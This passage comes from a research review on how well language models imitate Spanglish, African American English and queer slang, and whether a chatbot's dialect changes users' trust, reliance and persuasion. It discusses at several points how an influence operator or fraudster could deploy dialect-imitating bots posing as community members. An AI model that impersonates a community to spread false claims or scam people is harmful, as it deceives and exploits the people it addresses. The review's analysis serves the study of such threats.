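| Writer | Social media posts | Literary essays |
|---|---|---|
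| Human | 67% | 87% |
| Small Llama 3, trained | 53% | 56% |
| Small Llama 3 (chat version), trained | 49% | 42% |
| NLLB, trained | 47% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 46% | 32% |
| Large Llama 3.3, prompted | 38% | 33% |

The prompted models lost mainly because they failed to mix languages. One bilingual wrote *damm todos se casaron and we still single lol forever alone*. GPT-4o's version was *damn todos se casaron y nosotros seguimos solteros lol forever alone*, which is good Spanish with an English phrase at the end. GPT-4o made the fewest errors of any system on the social media posts, but 45 of its 50 were mixing errors, and its sentences were often entirely in one language. The judges had instructions to check first whether a sentence mixed languages naturally, so a fluent sentence in one language was bound to lose.

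Human writers beat every system, by a wide margin in the essays. The best imitator among the models was a small open-weight one that a single person could train and run, so GPT-4o's poor results would not have delayed a determined operator for long. The operator would have had more trouble checking the results. When Heredia and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same comparisons, it ranked its own sentences second only to the human ones, and its choices correlated only weakly with those of the human judges (0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement). An operator with no bilingual staff could easily choose the wrong system.

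A year later, getting a model to mix languages was no longer the obstacle. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 rewrite English trivia questions by mixing English with each of twelve other languages. One prompt told the model only to mix naturally, while others told it to keep the grammar of English or of the other language. Judges who didn't know which prompt had produced each version rated 100 questions per language for naturalness from 1 to 5.

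| Language mixed with English | Judges | English grammar | Model's choice | Other language's grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1 | 4.02 | 4.52 | 4.71 |
| Hindi (in Hindi script) | 1 | 4.38 | 4.76 | 4.93 |
| Korean | 1 | 4.06 | 4.59 | 4.80 |
| Indonesian | 1 | 3.70 | 4.25 | 4.49 |
| Chinese | 1 | 3.08 | 3.53 | 4.49 |
| Italian | 1 | 2.17 | 2.77 | 3.72 |
| French | 2 | 1.09 | 2.48 | 3.22 |
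| Toba Batak (Sumatra) | 1 | 2.47 | 2.71 | 2.70 |

The Spanish scores are high, but only one person gave them. French and Italian grammar are about as close to English as Spanish grammar is, so the gap between 4.02 for Spanish and 1.09 for French probably reflects differences between the judges as much as the model's ability. Comparing columns is more reliable, since the same judges rated all three. In every row except Toba Batak, the mixture sounded best when it used the other language's grammar.

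That instruction also made the model mix less. In the Spanish questions, it switched languages at 42% of word boundaries when it kept English grammar and at 26% when it kept Spanish grammar. The question *Cuánto dinero, en euros, se ordenó al cirujano?*, which Winata and colleagues give as an example of high naturalness, contains no distinctively English word, so Heredia's judges would have marked it down.

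*In which año did* and *Contra quién did* ("Against whom did") were among the phrases that sounded unnatural, while *What posición was Everton in* sounded fine. Under the equivalence constraint, one reason may be that Spanish has no counterpart of the *did* that English uses to form questions, so the two languages' structures diverge right after *año*, whereas *was* corresponds to the Spanish *estaba*.

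In the other languages, the judges noticed signs that would expose an imitator even when the grammar was right. Hindi speakers usually type Hindi mixed with English in the Latin alphabet, but GPT-5.2 often used Hindi script and wrote more polished sentences than the English originals. In Korean, it put dates in the wrong order. The twelve languages did not include Tagalog, although operators have already used models to write political comments in Taglish, the mix of Tagalog and English spoken in the Philippines.

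Spanglish is also unusual in trivia questions, and they don't show how often to use it. In a collection of recorded conversations among bilinguals in Miami, fewer than 6% of utterances switch languages mid-sentence. An account that mixed languages in every post would overuse Spanglish, much as models overuse some features of AAE.

### What bad mixing did to a shared task

Geckt and colleagues tested how bilinguals react when a chatbot mixes Spanish and English badly. They used the *Map Task*, in which two partners have similar maps and one describes a route so that the other can draw it. Each participant played four seven-minute games by text with a chatbot built on GPT-4, giving directions in two and following them in two. The participants lived in the United States and said they spoke Spanish fluently. The researchers recruited 50 for each version of the chatbot and kept 41 to 46 after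 dropping those who had not really taken part.

GPT-4 wrote ordinary replies, and a separate program mixed Spanish and English in them according to a fixed rule. So the experiments show how a given kind of mixing affects people, but not how well GPT-4 mixes the two languages itself.

In the first experiment, with 218 people, the program translated whole messages. When it switched language at random half the time, people rated their enjoyment at 70.0 out of 100, compared with 83.6 for unaltered replies, and their difficulty in communicating at 43.5, compared with 29.8. Geckt and colleagues give no standardised effect sizes, but dividing these gaps by the standard deviation of all the ratings gives about 0.6 and 0.5, which are medium-sized effects. The random switching had no significant effect on how long the games took or how accurate the routes were. People did not mind a chatbot that always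 answered in the language they had not just used, perhaps because they took it as a courtesy.

The second experiment, with 171 people, tested the gender pattern. GPT-4 wrote in Spanish, and the program replaced the names of objects on the map with English nouns.

| What the chatbot wrote | Enjoyment (0–100) | Difficulty communicating (0–100) | Self-rated success (0–100) | Distance from the correct route | Games finished in time |
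|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish only | 86.0 | 37.3 | 69.5 | 3.1 | 72% |
| *el fork* and *la spoon* | 77.9 | 42.3 | 65.1 | 3.6 | 66% |
| *el spoon* | 84.1 | 31.7 | 75.0 | 2.2 | 80% |
| *la fork* | 74.7 | 48.6 | 67.8 | 3.1 | 68% |

The *la fork* chatbot lowered enjoyment by about 11 points, or half a standard deviation, but it didn't make people worse at the task. The *la fork* group's routes were exactly as accurate as those of the Spanish-only group, although Geckt and colleagues write that ungrammatical mixing made participants less successful. Only the *el spoon* group stood out, with routes about a third of a standard deviation closer to the target. Its members had also rated their own Spanish higher than any other group had, which may explain some of the difference.

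The statistics for the ratings also look too favourable. Each person in the second experiment rated the task once, but the degrees of freedom in the published tests match 342 ratings, twice the number of people. If the analysis did count everyone twice, the drop in enjoyment for *la fork* would probably still be statistically significant after a correction, but the added difficulty in communicating probably would not.

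People enjoyed the chatbot that said *el fork* and *la spoon* less than plain Spanish, even though its articles all matched the gender of the Spanish nouns that the English ones replaced. It may have mixed the languages too often. The program had replaced nouns of both genders, so this chatbot produced about twice as many mixed phrases as the other two mixing chatbots. People may also have disliked the uncommon *la spoon*, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

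People also copied the chatbot's language mixing. They wrote 17 mixed phrases when it used only Spanish, 110 when it wrote *el spoon*, and 58 when it wrote *la fork*. The *la fork* group used the *el spoon* pattern only 3 times, against 43 in the *el spoon* group. Bilinguals apparently mix languages less freely with a partner who mixes them badly.

### Whether bilinguals want a chatbot that mixes

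According to *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026), Anshul Bawa and colleagues had found that multilingual users preferred chatbots that could mix languages, and Tanmay Parekh and colleagues had found that users thought such chatbots more natural than monolingual ones. Yet in both Map Task experiments, no chatbot that mixed languages got a higher average enjoyment rating than the unaltered one.

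The difference may lie in what the users expected. An earlier study by Emily Ahn and colleagues used a guessing game titled "Let's chat in Spanglish!" and told people that they could mix languages. In the versions that went best, between 37% and 44% of messages were mixed. Geckt and colleagues never mentioned mixing, and about 10% of messages in their study were mixed. Their participants were also lukewarm about mixing languages, rating their enjoyment of it 59 out of 100 on average, with large variation between participants.

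Bush and colleagues studied 42 university students on Curaçao and Aruba, where people commonly use Dutch, English, Spanish and the local Creole, Papiamentu or Papiamento. The students talked to a chatbot for five minutes about university and five minutes about local food and culture. They changed language between messages but rarely within one, and English dominated both conversations. The share of messages in Spanish or the Creole rose from 15% in the university conversation to 24% in the local one. The chatbot opened in English and had instructions to answer entirely in the language of the student's latest message, so it gave students no example of mixing to follow.

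These results suggest that a chatbot should use Spanglish only after the user does. Valdés Kroff and colleagues describe code-switching as something some bilinguals do around people they know are bilingual, and a chatbot that opens in Spanglish has not yet found out whether the user is.

### Spanglish as a sales pitch

Advertisers addressed bilinguals in Spanglish before chatbots did, and experiments on such advertising have measured persuasion. In *Advertising to Bilingual Consumers*, Luna and Peracchio (2005) compared a mostly Spanish slogan with an English word, *En mi kitchen nunca haría café con ninguna otra cafetera*, to a mostly English slogan with a Spanish word, *In my cocina I would never make coffee with any other coffee maker*.

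In a pilot study, Spanish slogans that switched to English persuaded people more than English slogans that switched to Spanish. Luna and Peracchio's explanation is that the switched word stands out. It then presumably brings to mind whatever the reader associates with its language, and English carries more prestige in the United States. In the main study the effect reversed among people with positive associations towards Spanish, who found the English slogan with a Spanish word more persuasive. As with Lambert's listeners in Montreal, how persuasive the language is depends on what the audience thinks of its own language. Someone who wants to exploit Spanglish would therefore need to know whether an audience is bilingual and how it feels about Spanish.

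The second set of experiments, in Luna, Lerman and Peracchio's *Structural Constraints in Code-Switched Advertising* (2005), tested ungrammatical switching between languages. The errors made an advertisement less persuasive only when people processed it in a "highly data-driven" way, attending to the wording itself. They did not put off people who were thinking about the message, for example by imagining what it described.

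This would explain why *la fork* bothered people in the Map Task, where a player has to read every word of a direction to draw the route. People rarely read social media comments that closely. Bad grammar may therefore expose a fake bilingual in a long conversation but do little to stop the same operator from posting hundreds of short comments.

Mixing languages has drawbacks even when it is done well. Alvarez (2020), in *Language effects on source credibility and persuasion among bilingual consumers*, showed 98 Hispanic bilingual students in south Florida an advertisement in which an invented spokesperson used English, Spanish or a mixture. Students who saw the mixed version rated the spokesperson as less expert and liked the brand less than students who saw a single-language version. Mixing had no significant effect on how trustworthy the spokesperson seemed, but with only about 33 students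 per version, the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

The University of Oregon study *Es Tan Pura y Tan Refrescante* found that bilingual Hispanics had a lower opinion of code-switching after seeing a Spanglish slogan. This may be because a company's Spanglish comes across as mocking imitation, or because the slogan itself was bad.

### Regional norms and false claims

All this research treats Spanglish as more uniform than it is. A Cuban American in Miami or a Puerto Rican in New York would probably call a bus *guagua*, while a Mexican American in Texas would more likely say *camión*. Communities that speak the same two languages also differ in how they combine them, and Geckt and colleagues note that a switch that sounds natural to some bilinguals can be unacceptable to others. Their second experiment pooled 35 people from California, 22 from Florida, 20 from Texas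 and 9 from New York with others from around the country, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The literary essays in Heredia and colleagues' study were all by one author, and the Spanish ratings in Winata and colleagues' study came from one judge.

A model could therefore write Spanglish that a national panel accepts but that people in one Miami neighbourhood immediately recognise as coming from elsewhere. It could also do better than the averages suggest if an operator gave it posts from that neighbourhood to copy, which is how models produced their most convincing AAE. Nobody has tested either possibility.

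The larger gap is that none of this work tested whether fluent Spanglish makes a false statement more believable. The advertising studies measured how people felt about slogans, brands and spokespeople, the Map Task measured enjoyment and accuracy, and the judges rated style. Alvarez's results suggest that Spanglish might not help when the claim depends on expertise, such as one about a vaccine, because mixing the languages made the speaker seem less expert. But if the rumour is that the police are checking papers at the polling station on the corner, readers would believe it because the writer seems to live nearby, so sounding like a neighbour may matter more than sounding educated.

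## Trust and reliance when a chatbot uses the user's dialect

Companies and fraudsters who make a chatbot use a person's dialect both want that person to act on its answers, not just to like its style.

Researchers can study how a chatbot's use of dialect affects people by measuring trust or reliance. They can measure *trust* by asking people about it, usually by having them agree or disagree that the system was honest or dependable. They can measure *reliance* by observing how often people accept the system's suggestions instead of using their own judgment. People may rely on a system they distrust if they have no better option. For example, a driver who distrusts her satnav may still follow it through a strange city at night. *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it*, an interview study of disabled people and generative AI, is named for this pattern. Reliance matters more to anyone trying to exploit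 a dialect, because a scam succeeds when the victim sends money, even if they feel uneasy.

### Two agents and twenty hard questions

Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) measured both trust and reliance in *Not Like Us, Hunty*. They recruited 498 Black Americans who often used African American English (AAE) and 487 LGBTQ+ Americans who often used queer slang, such as *slay* and *throwing shade*, much of which comes from drag performers and AAE. Earlier research had linked warmth in a system's wording to greater reliance, so they expected people to trust an agent more, and rely on it more, when it used their own sociolect.

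Each participant watched two short videos that psychologists use to show how much people miss. In one, somebody in a gorilla suit appears while a group passes basketballs around. In the other, the shirts and the background change colour during a card trick. After each video, participants answered ten questions about details that hardly anybody would notice, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question, they chose either to use an AI agent's response or to work out the answer alone. Agent Red wrote in Standard American English and Agent Blue wrote in the participant's sociolect. Every participant encountered both agents, in varying order.

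Participants saw only the opening words of an answer, such as *Of course, I think it's* from Agent Red or *Fa sho, I feel like it's* from Agent Blue. Basoah and colleagues withheld the answers themselves so that participants couldn't judge whether they were plausible and had almost nothing but the wording to go on. The researchers generated the sociolect phrases in advance with GPT-4 and kept those that at least four out of five online checkers recognised as the right sociolect.

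Under the scoring rules, participants gained points for accepting a correct suggestion, lost points for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for working out the answer alone, even if they were right. Nobody calculated the points, but a participant who wanted a positive score had to accept some suggestions. That probably helps explain why people accepted around 70% of the suggestions from each agent.

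The statistics cover only the 399 AAE speakers and 406 queer slang speakers who said Agent Blue was "definitely" using the sociolect and Agent Red was "not at all" using it. In the table, *d* is the size of the gap between the two agents.

| Measure | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, standard agent | 72.0% | 71.2% |
| Suggestions accepted, sociolect agent | 68.4% (*d* = 0.12) | 68.7% (*d* = 0.08, not significant) |
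| Trust | Higher for standard (*d* = 0.19) | No significant difference (*d* = 0.03) |
| Satisfaction | Higher for standard (*d* = 0.20) | No significant difference (*d* = 0.07) |
| Frustration | Lower for standard (*d* = 0.22) | Lower for standard (*d* = 0.25) |
| Social presence | No significant difference (*d* = 0.06) | Higher for slang (*d* = 0.23) |
| Share preferring the standard agent | 70% (*d* = 0.43) | 50% |

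*Social presence* is the feeling of dealing with someone warm and sociable. It is the only measure on which either group rated the sociolect agent significantly higher.

### How much these gaps amount to

The statistic *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If you drew one AAE speaker's acceptance rate for the standard agent and another's for the AAE agent at random, a *d* of 0.12 means the first would be higher about 53 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. The same comparison gives 55 for trust, and for queer slang speakers' sense of social presence it gives 57 in favour of the slang agent.

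In the task, AAE speakers accepted 7.2 of the standard agent's ten suggestions and 6.8 of the AAE agent's, a difference of roughly one suggestion for every three people. Given the published p-value (0.033), the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly seven percentage points. The difference would also not be statistically significant after correcting for the half-dozen measures that Basoah and colleagues tested, though the results for trust, satisfaction, frustration and preference would be.

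AAE speakers clearly preferred standard English, with 70% choosing the standard agent. However, a choice between two options doesn't measure how strong each person's preference is, and the small gaps in trust and satisfaction suggest that most had only a slight preference.

AAE speakers relied 3.5 points less on the chatbot when it used their sociolect, and queer slang speakers relied 2.5 points less on it when it used theirs. Only the first gap was statistically significant, but the two are close enough that the groups behaved almost alike. The groups did differ on trust and preference.

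Neither group relied more on the agent that used the group's own sociolect. For the queer slang speakers, the plausible change in reliance ranges from a drop of about five points to a rise of about a third of a point, so any increase of the kind Basoah and colleagues expected is probably very small.

### Feeling close to an agent without relying on it

Queer slang speakers found the agent that used slang more sociable than the one that didn't and just as trustworthy, but if anything they accepted fewer of its suggestions. A company would therefore conclude that the slang was working if it surveyed these users about warmth, but not if it counted the suggestions they accepted.

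Reported trust predicted reliance only weakly. Correlations ranged from 0.26 for AAE speakers with the AAE agent to 0.39 for queer slang speakers with the slang agent, so trust accounted for 7% to 15% of the variation in reliance. Preference was also a weak predictor. On questions they could not answer themselves, AAE speakers accepted 73% of suggestions from the agent they preferred and 67% from the other.

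The trust score also combines qualities that a dialect might affect in opposite ways. Participants rated whether each agent was honest, trustworthy, dependable and reliable, and Basoah and colleagues report one combined result. The Viennese students in Soukup's study rated dialect speakers as more honest but, in most cases, not as more trustworthy. An AAE agent that seemed more honest but less dependable could have an ordinary average score.

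The reliance measure is also limited because no suggestion contained an answer. Nobody could rely on an agent too much or too little, so the experiment cannot show whether a familiar dialect makes people accept wrong answers, which is the outcome that matters most for deception.

### The reasons people gave

Participants also explained their preference between the agents in their own words, and the researchers sorted the comments by theme. AAE speakers who praised the standard agent mostly found it easy to understand (78 comments) or suitably formal (58). Another 27 called it reliable and 19 called it normal, including one who wrote that it sounded "like an actual AI".

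Complaints about the AAE agent were rarer than one might expect from these numbers. Seventeen comments described its language as unnatural, 13 as unserious ("Agent Blue sounds like a prank"), 8 as improper English and 7 as disrespectful. One person disliked the idea of AI using AAE, "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black". The most common theme in comments on the agent was that it resonated (44 comments). One participant wrote, "Her answers felt more like me talking."

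Basoah and colleagues think AAE speakers preferred standard English mainly because the model could not use AAE naturally or respectfully. They also suggest that a machine imitating AAE encroaches on Black cultural space, since it can never belong to the group. Some participants clearly felt that way, but far more wrote about clarity and formality than about offence, so the comments only modestly support that explanation.

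Queer slang speakers were more divided and more entertained. The researchers tagged 156 comments, about a third, as expressing positive emotions towards the slang agent ("I enjoy being called diva!"). Another 34 described its slang as exaggerated, and 26 described it as disrespectful. One participant wrote that it sounded like "a straight person attempting to write a gay person speaking". Twenty-eight people found the standard agent bland.

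Queer slang was received better than AAE, perhaps because people learn the two differently. Basoah and colleagues point out that people often learn AAE at home as a first language, while most queer people pick up queer slang later in life. A chatbot that imitates AAE therefore presumably seems more presumptuous. The wording may also have contributed. The queer slang version changed only the greeting, so *Hi friend, I'm fairly certain it's* became *Hi henny, I'm fairly certain it's*. In the AAE version, GPT-4 also changed *I'm fairly certain it's* to *kinda certain it's*, which sounds less sure.

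Some of what looks like a reaction to African American English (AAE) may be a reaction to hedging. The researchers took their confidence phrases from an earlier study by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, in which people relied on a system 64% of the time when it began with *I believe it's* and 44% of the time when it began with *I think it's*. One of the ten AAE suggestions changed *I believe it's* to *think it's*. If that change had the same effect here, it would lower average reliance over the ten questions by two points, more than half of the gap between the standard agent and the AAE agent.

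### The same dialect in text and in speech

*Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) varied how much African American English (AAE) a chatbot used and whether people read or heard it. The researchers took 100 ten-turn conversations from a collection of model-written dialogues, 20 each from customer service, commerce, healthcare, education and companionship. Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each rewrote the chatbot's turns as a middle-aged woman would say them, with low, medium and high amounts of AAE. The researchers compared the resulting nine chatbots with a standard English version.

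Twelve university students who had grown up around AAE and often used it rated the written conversations on five-point scales. The standard English chatbot scored best on every quality related to how it treated the user, and its lead was widest on trustworthiness and suitability for its role. The more AAE a chatbot used, the worse its ratings. Even the chatbots that used the most AAE were rated on the inoffensive side of the scale, and few of Basoah's participants had complained of disrespect either. The raters also noted that most models sounded like young men, regardless of their instructions.

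For the spoken test, Finch and colleagues used a program that can speak any text in the voice of a short recording. They gave it Claude's versions and a clip of a Black woman from a CORAAL interview. Eight raters compared four chatbots with this voice, one using standard English wording and the others using low, medium and high AAE, with a chatbot that had a Standard American voice and standard wording.

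This time, raters scored the in-group voice, a Black voice with standard English wording, above the Standard American voice on every measure of conversation quality, including how well it seemed to understand the user and how much they would want to talk to it. With a little AAE in the wording, the Black voice still scored higher on warmth, similarity to the rater and appeal. With a lot of AAE, it scored below the Standard American voice on most measures.

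Speech probably differs from text because an accent can signal group membership without any change to the words. A voice can sound Black without using slang, dropping verbs or breaking grammar rules taught in school, and many Black professionals speak this way at work. Text has no accent, so a model imitating a Black speaker in writing has to use nonstandard grammar or spelling. Finch and colleagues found that their models mostly changed spelling. In heavy AAE, the models averaged more than three respellings per turn to show pronunciation, and these accounted for more of the difference from lighter AAE than grammar did.

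Earlier research on accents is mixed. According to the review in *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning* (2026), early studies found that users prefer agents that share their linguistic background and consider them more expert, even when the agents perform identically. Other studies found that listeners hear Black accents as friendlier and funnier but less competent. Finch's raters did not show this pattern, perhaps because they were all AAE speakers.

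The spoken result is promising but preliminary. It rests on eight students and one recording per accent, and the gains were modest. The Black voice came from an interview and the Standard American voice from a collection of recorded readings. Raters also found the Black voice slightly more natural, so they may have liked the speaker rather than the accent.

In both tests, the raters saw a chatbot use their dialect with someone who used standard English. In one written example, a woman politely asks a hotel to help find her husband, and the chatbot replies that it "done checked and ain't seein' no reservation like that". The original reply began with an apology, but the AAE version begins with *Look here*. A rater could easily rate the AAE reply lower for rudeness without objecting to AAE.

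The raters also judged conversations they weren't part of, which can change their ratings. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026) compared people who talked with a voice assistant to people who only watched such a conversation. Those who took part, with software altering their voices, gave the assistant an average trust rating of 1.33, while observers gave it 3.44. The study looked at assistants that treated users badly because of their speech, rather than assistants that imitate it, but it suggests that observers' ratings are a poor guide to how people feel in their own conversations.

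### Setting, exaggeration and the expected sound of a machine

AAE may have seemed out of place to Basoah's participants, who were answering factual questions, because most people who speak a dialect switch towards the standard when they deal with an institution. Some comments fit this explanation. One participant would choose the standard agent for professional purposes but thought either would do for casual ones. However, the setting cannot be the whole explanation, because Finch's raters judged the same 100 conversations in text and in speech, and light AAE lowered a chatbot's ratings in text but raised several of them in speech. Comparing the companionship conversations with the healthcare ones would test the effect of setting directly, but the scores that Finch and colleagues discuss are averages over all five roles.

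There is more evidence for exaggeration. Ratings fell steadily as Finch's chatbots used more AAE. Basoah's AAE agent opened five of its ten suggestions with *Fa sho*, while the slang agent opened three with *Yasss queen!* "Even people who use LGBTQ slang don't talk like that constantly," one participant complained. The researchers' method of choosing phrases probably made this worse. Their checkers for AAE came from the general public, not from AAE speakers, and had to pick the dialect out of a list that included Southern and Caribbean English. This test favored phrases that outsiders would easily recognize, but real speakers often go several sentences without using any distinctive feature.

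The suggestion for the colour of the woman's watch began with an incorrect phrase, *Yo, I'm kinda sure it be*. Habitual *be* is wrong here, as it was for the single baptismal pool, because the watch in the video has one colour. An AAE speaker would notice the error even if a checker did not.

Exaggeration cannot explain the whole difference, because in text even the lightest AAE did worse than standard English. People may also have a settled idea of how a machine should sound. Of the 399 AAE speakers whose answers Basoah and colleagues analysed, 78% used a language model at least weekly, and those models would nearly always have answered in standard English. Comparing frequent users with infrequent ones might show whether habit matters, but only 37 people used a model less than once a month.

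The expectation may be about race as well as language. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2026), in *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence*, ran studies in the United States, Japan and India. According to Dolan (2026), in *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds*, participants tended to associate AI with Whiteness even when it had no face, voice, name or body. Those who did so more strongly also tended to trust AI's recommendations more. If people trust a chatbot partly because it seems White, they may trust one that writes AAE less. Researchers at the University of Cambridge had already listed virtual assistants' dialects, along with stock images and film robots, as things that make AI look White.

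Race may be a proxy for status here. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that large bodies of text associated AI more closely with White people, men, the young and the rich than with other groups. When they used language models to fill in missing words, the association with wealth was as strong as the one with Whiteness (0.33 each, in units comparable to *d*). An experiment with 97 Chinese participants found the same four associations. Standard English is associated with schooling and money as well as with Whiteness, so people could expect it from a machine without thinking about race.

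Finch's spoken test counts against the racial version of this explanation. If AAE speakers marked down any machine that did not sound White, the Black voice should have scored lower, but it scored higher. A study of avatars also counts against it. In the University of Georgia's *Racial stereotypes vary in digital interactions*, participants rated bots with Black avatars as more competent than White or Asian ones, even though many of them said Black people are commonly stereotyped as less competent. Robotics researchers also often disagree about whether people see robots as having a race at all, according to *Scientific American*.

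The evidence suggests that AAE speakers do not mind a machine that sounds Black, but give lower ratings to one that advises them in written AAE, especially when the AAE is heavy, repetitive or wrong. If so, they object partly to the informality and partly to the bad imitation, and better models will reduce only the second objection.

### What changes when nobody knows it is a machine

Participants in Basoah's experiment knew from the instructions that they were dealing with an AI agent. They never held a conversation with it, and the phrases they saw came from a fixed list. The experiment measured how people respond to a disclosed AI that uses their dialect, so it cannot show how much they would trust a bot they took for a person. It also had no comparison group that was not told, so the lack of any gain in reliance does not prove that disclosure protected participants.

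One participant thought she would not take the African American English (AAE) agent seriously because "I'm not speaking with an actual Black person". That objection depends on knowing that the speaker is a machine. An account that hides this in a neighbourhood group or comment thread avoids the objection and two of the other obstacles. AAE or slang suits these casual settings, where standard English may stand out, and readers who are not thinking about AI do not judge the account by how they expect an AI to sound. Exaggerated dialect could still give the operator away.

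## Persuasion by bots that sound like the audience

An influence campaign has to change people's opinions, and people can enjoy a chatbot's voice or accept its suggestions in a quiz without changing theirs. If people give more weight to arguments from someone who talks like them, a bot that sounds like its audience should change opinions more than one that doesn't. Few experiments have tested this, and the subjects of the largest one did not know they were in it.

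### A debate partner who talks like you

The most direct test, and one of the smallest, is *Why Are You Arguing With Me?* (McMahon, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University in which 20 people debated GPT-4o mini by text on six statements, such as *Everyone should receive participation awards*. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 and explained it in at least 30 words. They then argued for up to five minutes with an agent that took the opposite side, and rated the statement again.

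In three of the debates, "Agent Star" copied the participant's style by reusing their words, pronouns and sentence structure. In the other three, "Agent Sun" avoided the participant's words. Early versions of Sun sounded unnatural, so McMahon let it write as an analyst or a policy adviser, whichever was further from the participant's style. She expected Star to be more persuasive.

| Measure | Matching agent | Mismatched agent | p-value |
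|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the agent's side (points out of 100) | 5.7 | 7.2 | 0.97 |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.08 | 2.79 | 0.22 |
| "I understood the system's arguments" (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.16 | 0.03 |
| "The conversations were mentally demanding" (1–5) | 2.11 | 2.74 | 0.03 |
| People who moved away from the agent's side | 1 | 5 | not tested |

The mismatched agent moved people more on average, but only because of a few large shifts. McMahon's test ranks participants by how differently the two agents moved them, then adds up the ranks on each side. With 20 people, an even split would give 105, and the result was 104. The mismatched agent persuaded some people a lot and pushed others further toward their original opinion, while the matching agent mostly produced small shifts toward the position it argued for. The two results with p-values of 0.03 were among eleven questions tested, and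 neither would remain significant after correcting for that number.

The sample was mostly students and acquaintances. Of the 17 who filled in the background survey, 11 did not have English as a first language and 7 worked or studied in computing or AI. Participants also barely noticed the matching. They rated how much each bot communicated like them, giving Star 2.95 out of 5 and Sun 2.42, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reusing someone's words is also very different from speaking their dialect, because it doesn't indicate which group the speaker belongs to.

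The two agents differed in more than style. Sun could sound like an expert and cite evidence, whereas Star had to build its arguments from whatever the participant had typed, sometimes only "ok". One participant complained that Star "just repeated the same structure and arguments". With the matching agent, people who reported more trust tended to change their minds less (a correlation of −0.52), perhaps because they saw it as an honest but weak opponent.

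So the thesis cannot show that mismatched speech persuades better. It does suggest that a model imitating someone's way of talking may have less room to argue, a problem an operator would have to manage. It also contains no sign of the advantage McMahon expected, much as Basoah and colleagues found no gain in reliance when a chatbot used its users' own sociolect.

### A foreign label that cost trust but not persuasion

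Participants can also learn a speaker's group from a label. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) told 403 American adults that they would talk to a new model from either an American company ("DiscoveryAI") or a Chinese one ("ZhengheAI"). Everyone actually talked to GPT-4o. The sample matched the US population on age, sex and ethnicity, and the data are from April 2026.

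Each person debated one of two statements for three rounds, either that some government surveillance is necessary for national security or that social media makes people stupid. The model always argued against the person's starting view. On a scale where 100 means full agreement with the model's side, average attitudes moved from 25 to 36, or 0.59 standard deviations. Most people therefore still disagreed with the model, but less strongly.

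The label made no detectable difference to that shift. A null result can mean that a study was too small, so Liu and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out a difference big enough to matter. They could rule out any gap larger than 0.28 standard deviations overall, but the samples for individual topics were too small to rule out a gap of that size.

People did notice the label, and before the conversation they rated the "Chinese" model lower on human-like trust (whether it seemed caring and sincere; *d* = 0.26) but just as competent. Their lower trust was not apparent during the debate, when only 10 of 1,209 messages insulted the model or its origin, split about evenly between the two labels.

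Both models talked in the same polite American way, so the experiment varied only what people believed about the speaker. Bots that imitate a community change the voice instead. The topics were also ones on which China and the United States have no obvious disagreement, and nobody debated a model that lied or pushed hard. The experiment had no comparison group that skipped the debate, so some of the 10-point shift may have come from people who started with strong ratings and would have given milder ones the second time anyway, though that would not affect the comparison between labels.

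Other labels may matter more. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by DiGiuseppe and Robison, who found that people were less persuaded by a model they thought had a partisan bias. Liu and colleagues suspect that a rival country feels more remote to most Americans than the other party does. If so, group identity affects persuasion mainly when the audience already feels the conflict, and a campaign would choose such audiences.

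Three rounds of debate also give people plenty of argument to respond to, so cues about the speaker probably have less influence. A reader scrolling past a two-line comment has little to go on except the voice and the claimed identity. No experiment here tests comments that short.

### How persuasive models are to begin with

A model's ability to sound like its audience would matter less if models were poor persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants that compared models directly with human persuaders, and found that the two were about equally persuasive on average. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09.

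About 76% of the variation between the results behind that average reflects real differences between the studies, not chance. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain these differences by the model, the topic, and whether people held a conversation or read a single message. When they included all three in one analysis, conversations came out as more persuasive than single messages. But that analysis fits five effects to twelve data points, and in it GPT-3 also came out as more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

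The newest model in the pool was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, so the strongest current models may well do better. Most participants were paid American volunteers on survey sites. Only one of the seven studies tailored its messages to the recipient. Hölbling and colleagues did not record whether the persuader seemed to be from the recipient's group, so the analysis provides a baseline but does not show the effect of an in-group voice.

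An impostor can benefit from using a model even if its messages are no more persuasive than a person's, because each one costs little to produce. In the studies, human messages tended to be more vivid and personal, and model messages more analytical. An impostor might therefore add personal stories, which the model would have to invent because it has no childhood or medical history to draw on.

### Simulated audiences

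Some researchers save money by replacing human volunteers with models. Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, a master's thesis at Eindhoven University of Technology, gave nine models 18 invented characters to play. One model wrote an argument in character about a propaganda statement. Another, playing a sceptic, answered five questions about the statement before and after reading the argument. Roy sorted the characters by how much of their backgrounds they shared (about 0%, 50% or 90%) to see whether similar characters persuade each other more.

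If a model playing a sceptic were persuaded more by a bot that sounds like its character, that would be weak evidence about people, because the model has no opinion of its own to protect. It predicts what the character would say from text written by people, which often repeats the idea that we listen to our own kind. The simulation may therefore reproduce the assumption that the researcher wanted to test. Models that wrote life stories for Black narrators relied on stock hardships, and a model playing a sceptic may likewise rely on stock reactions.

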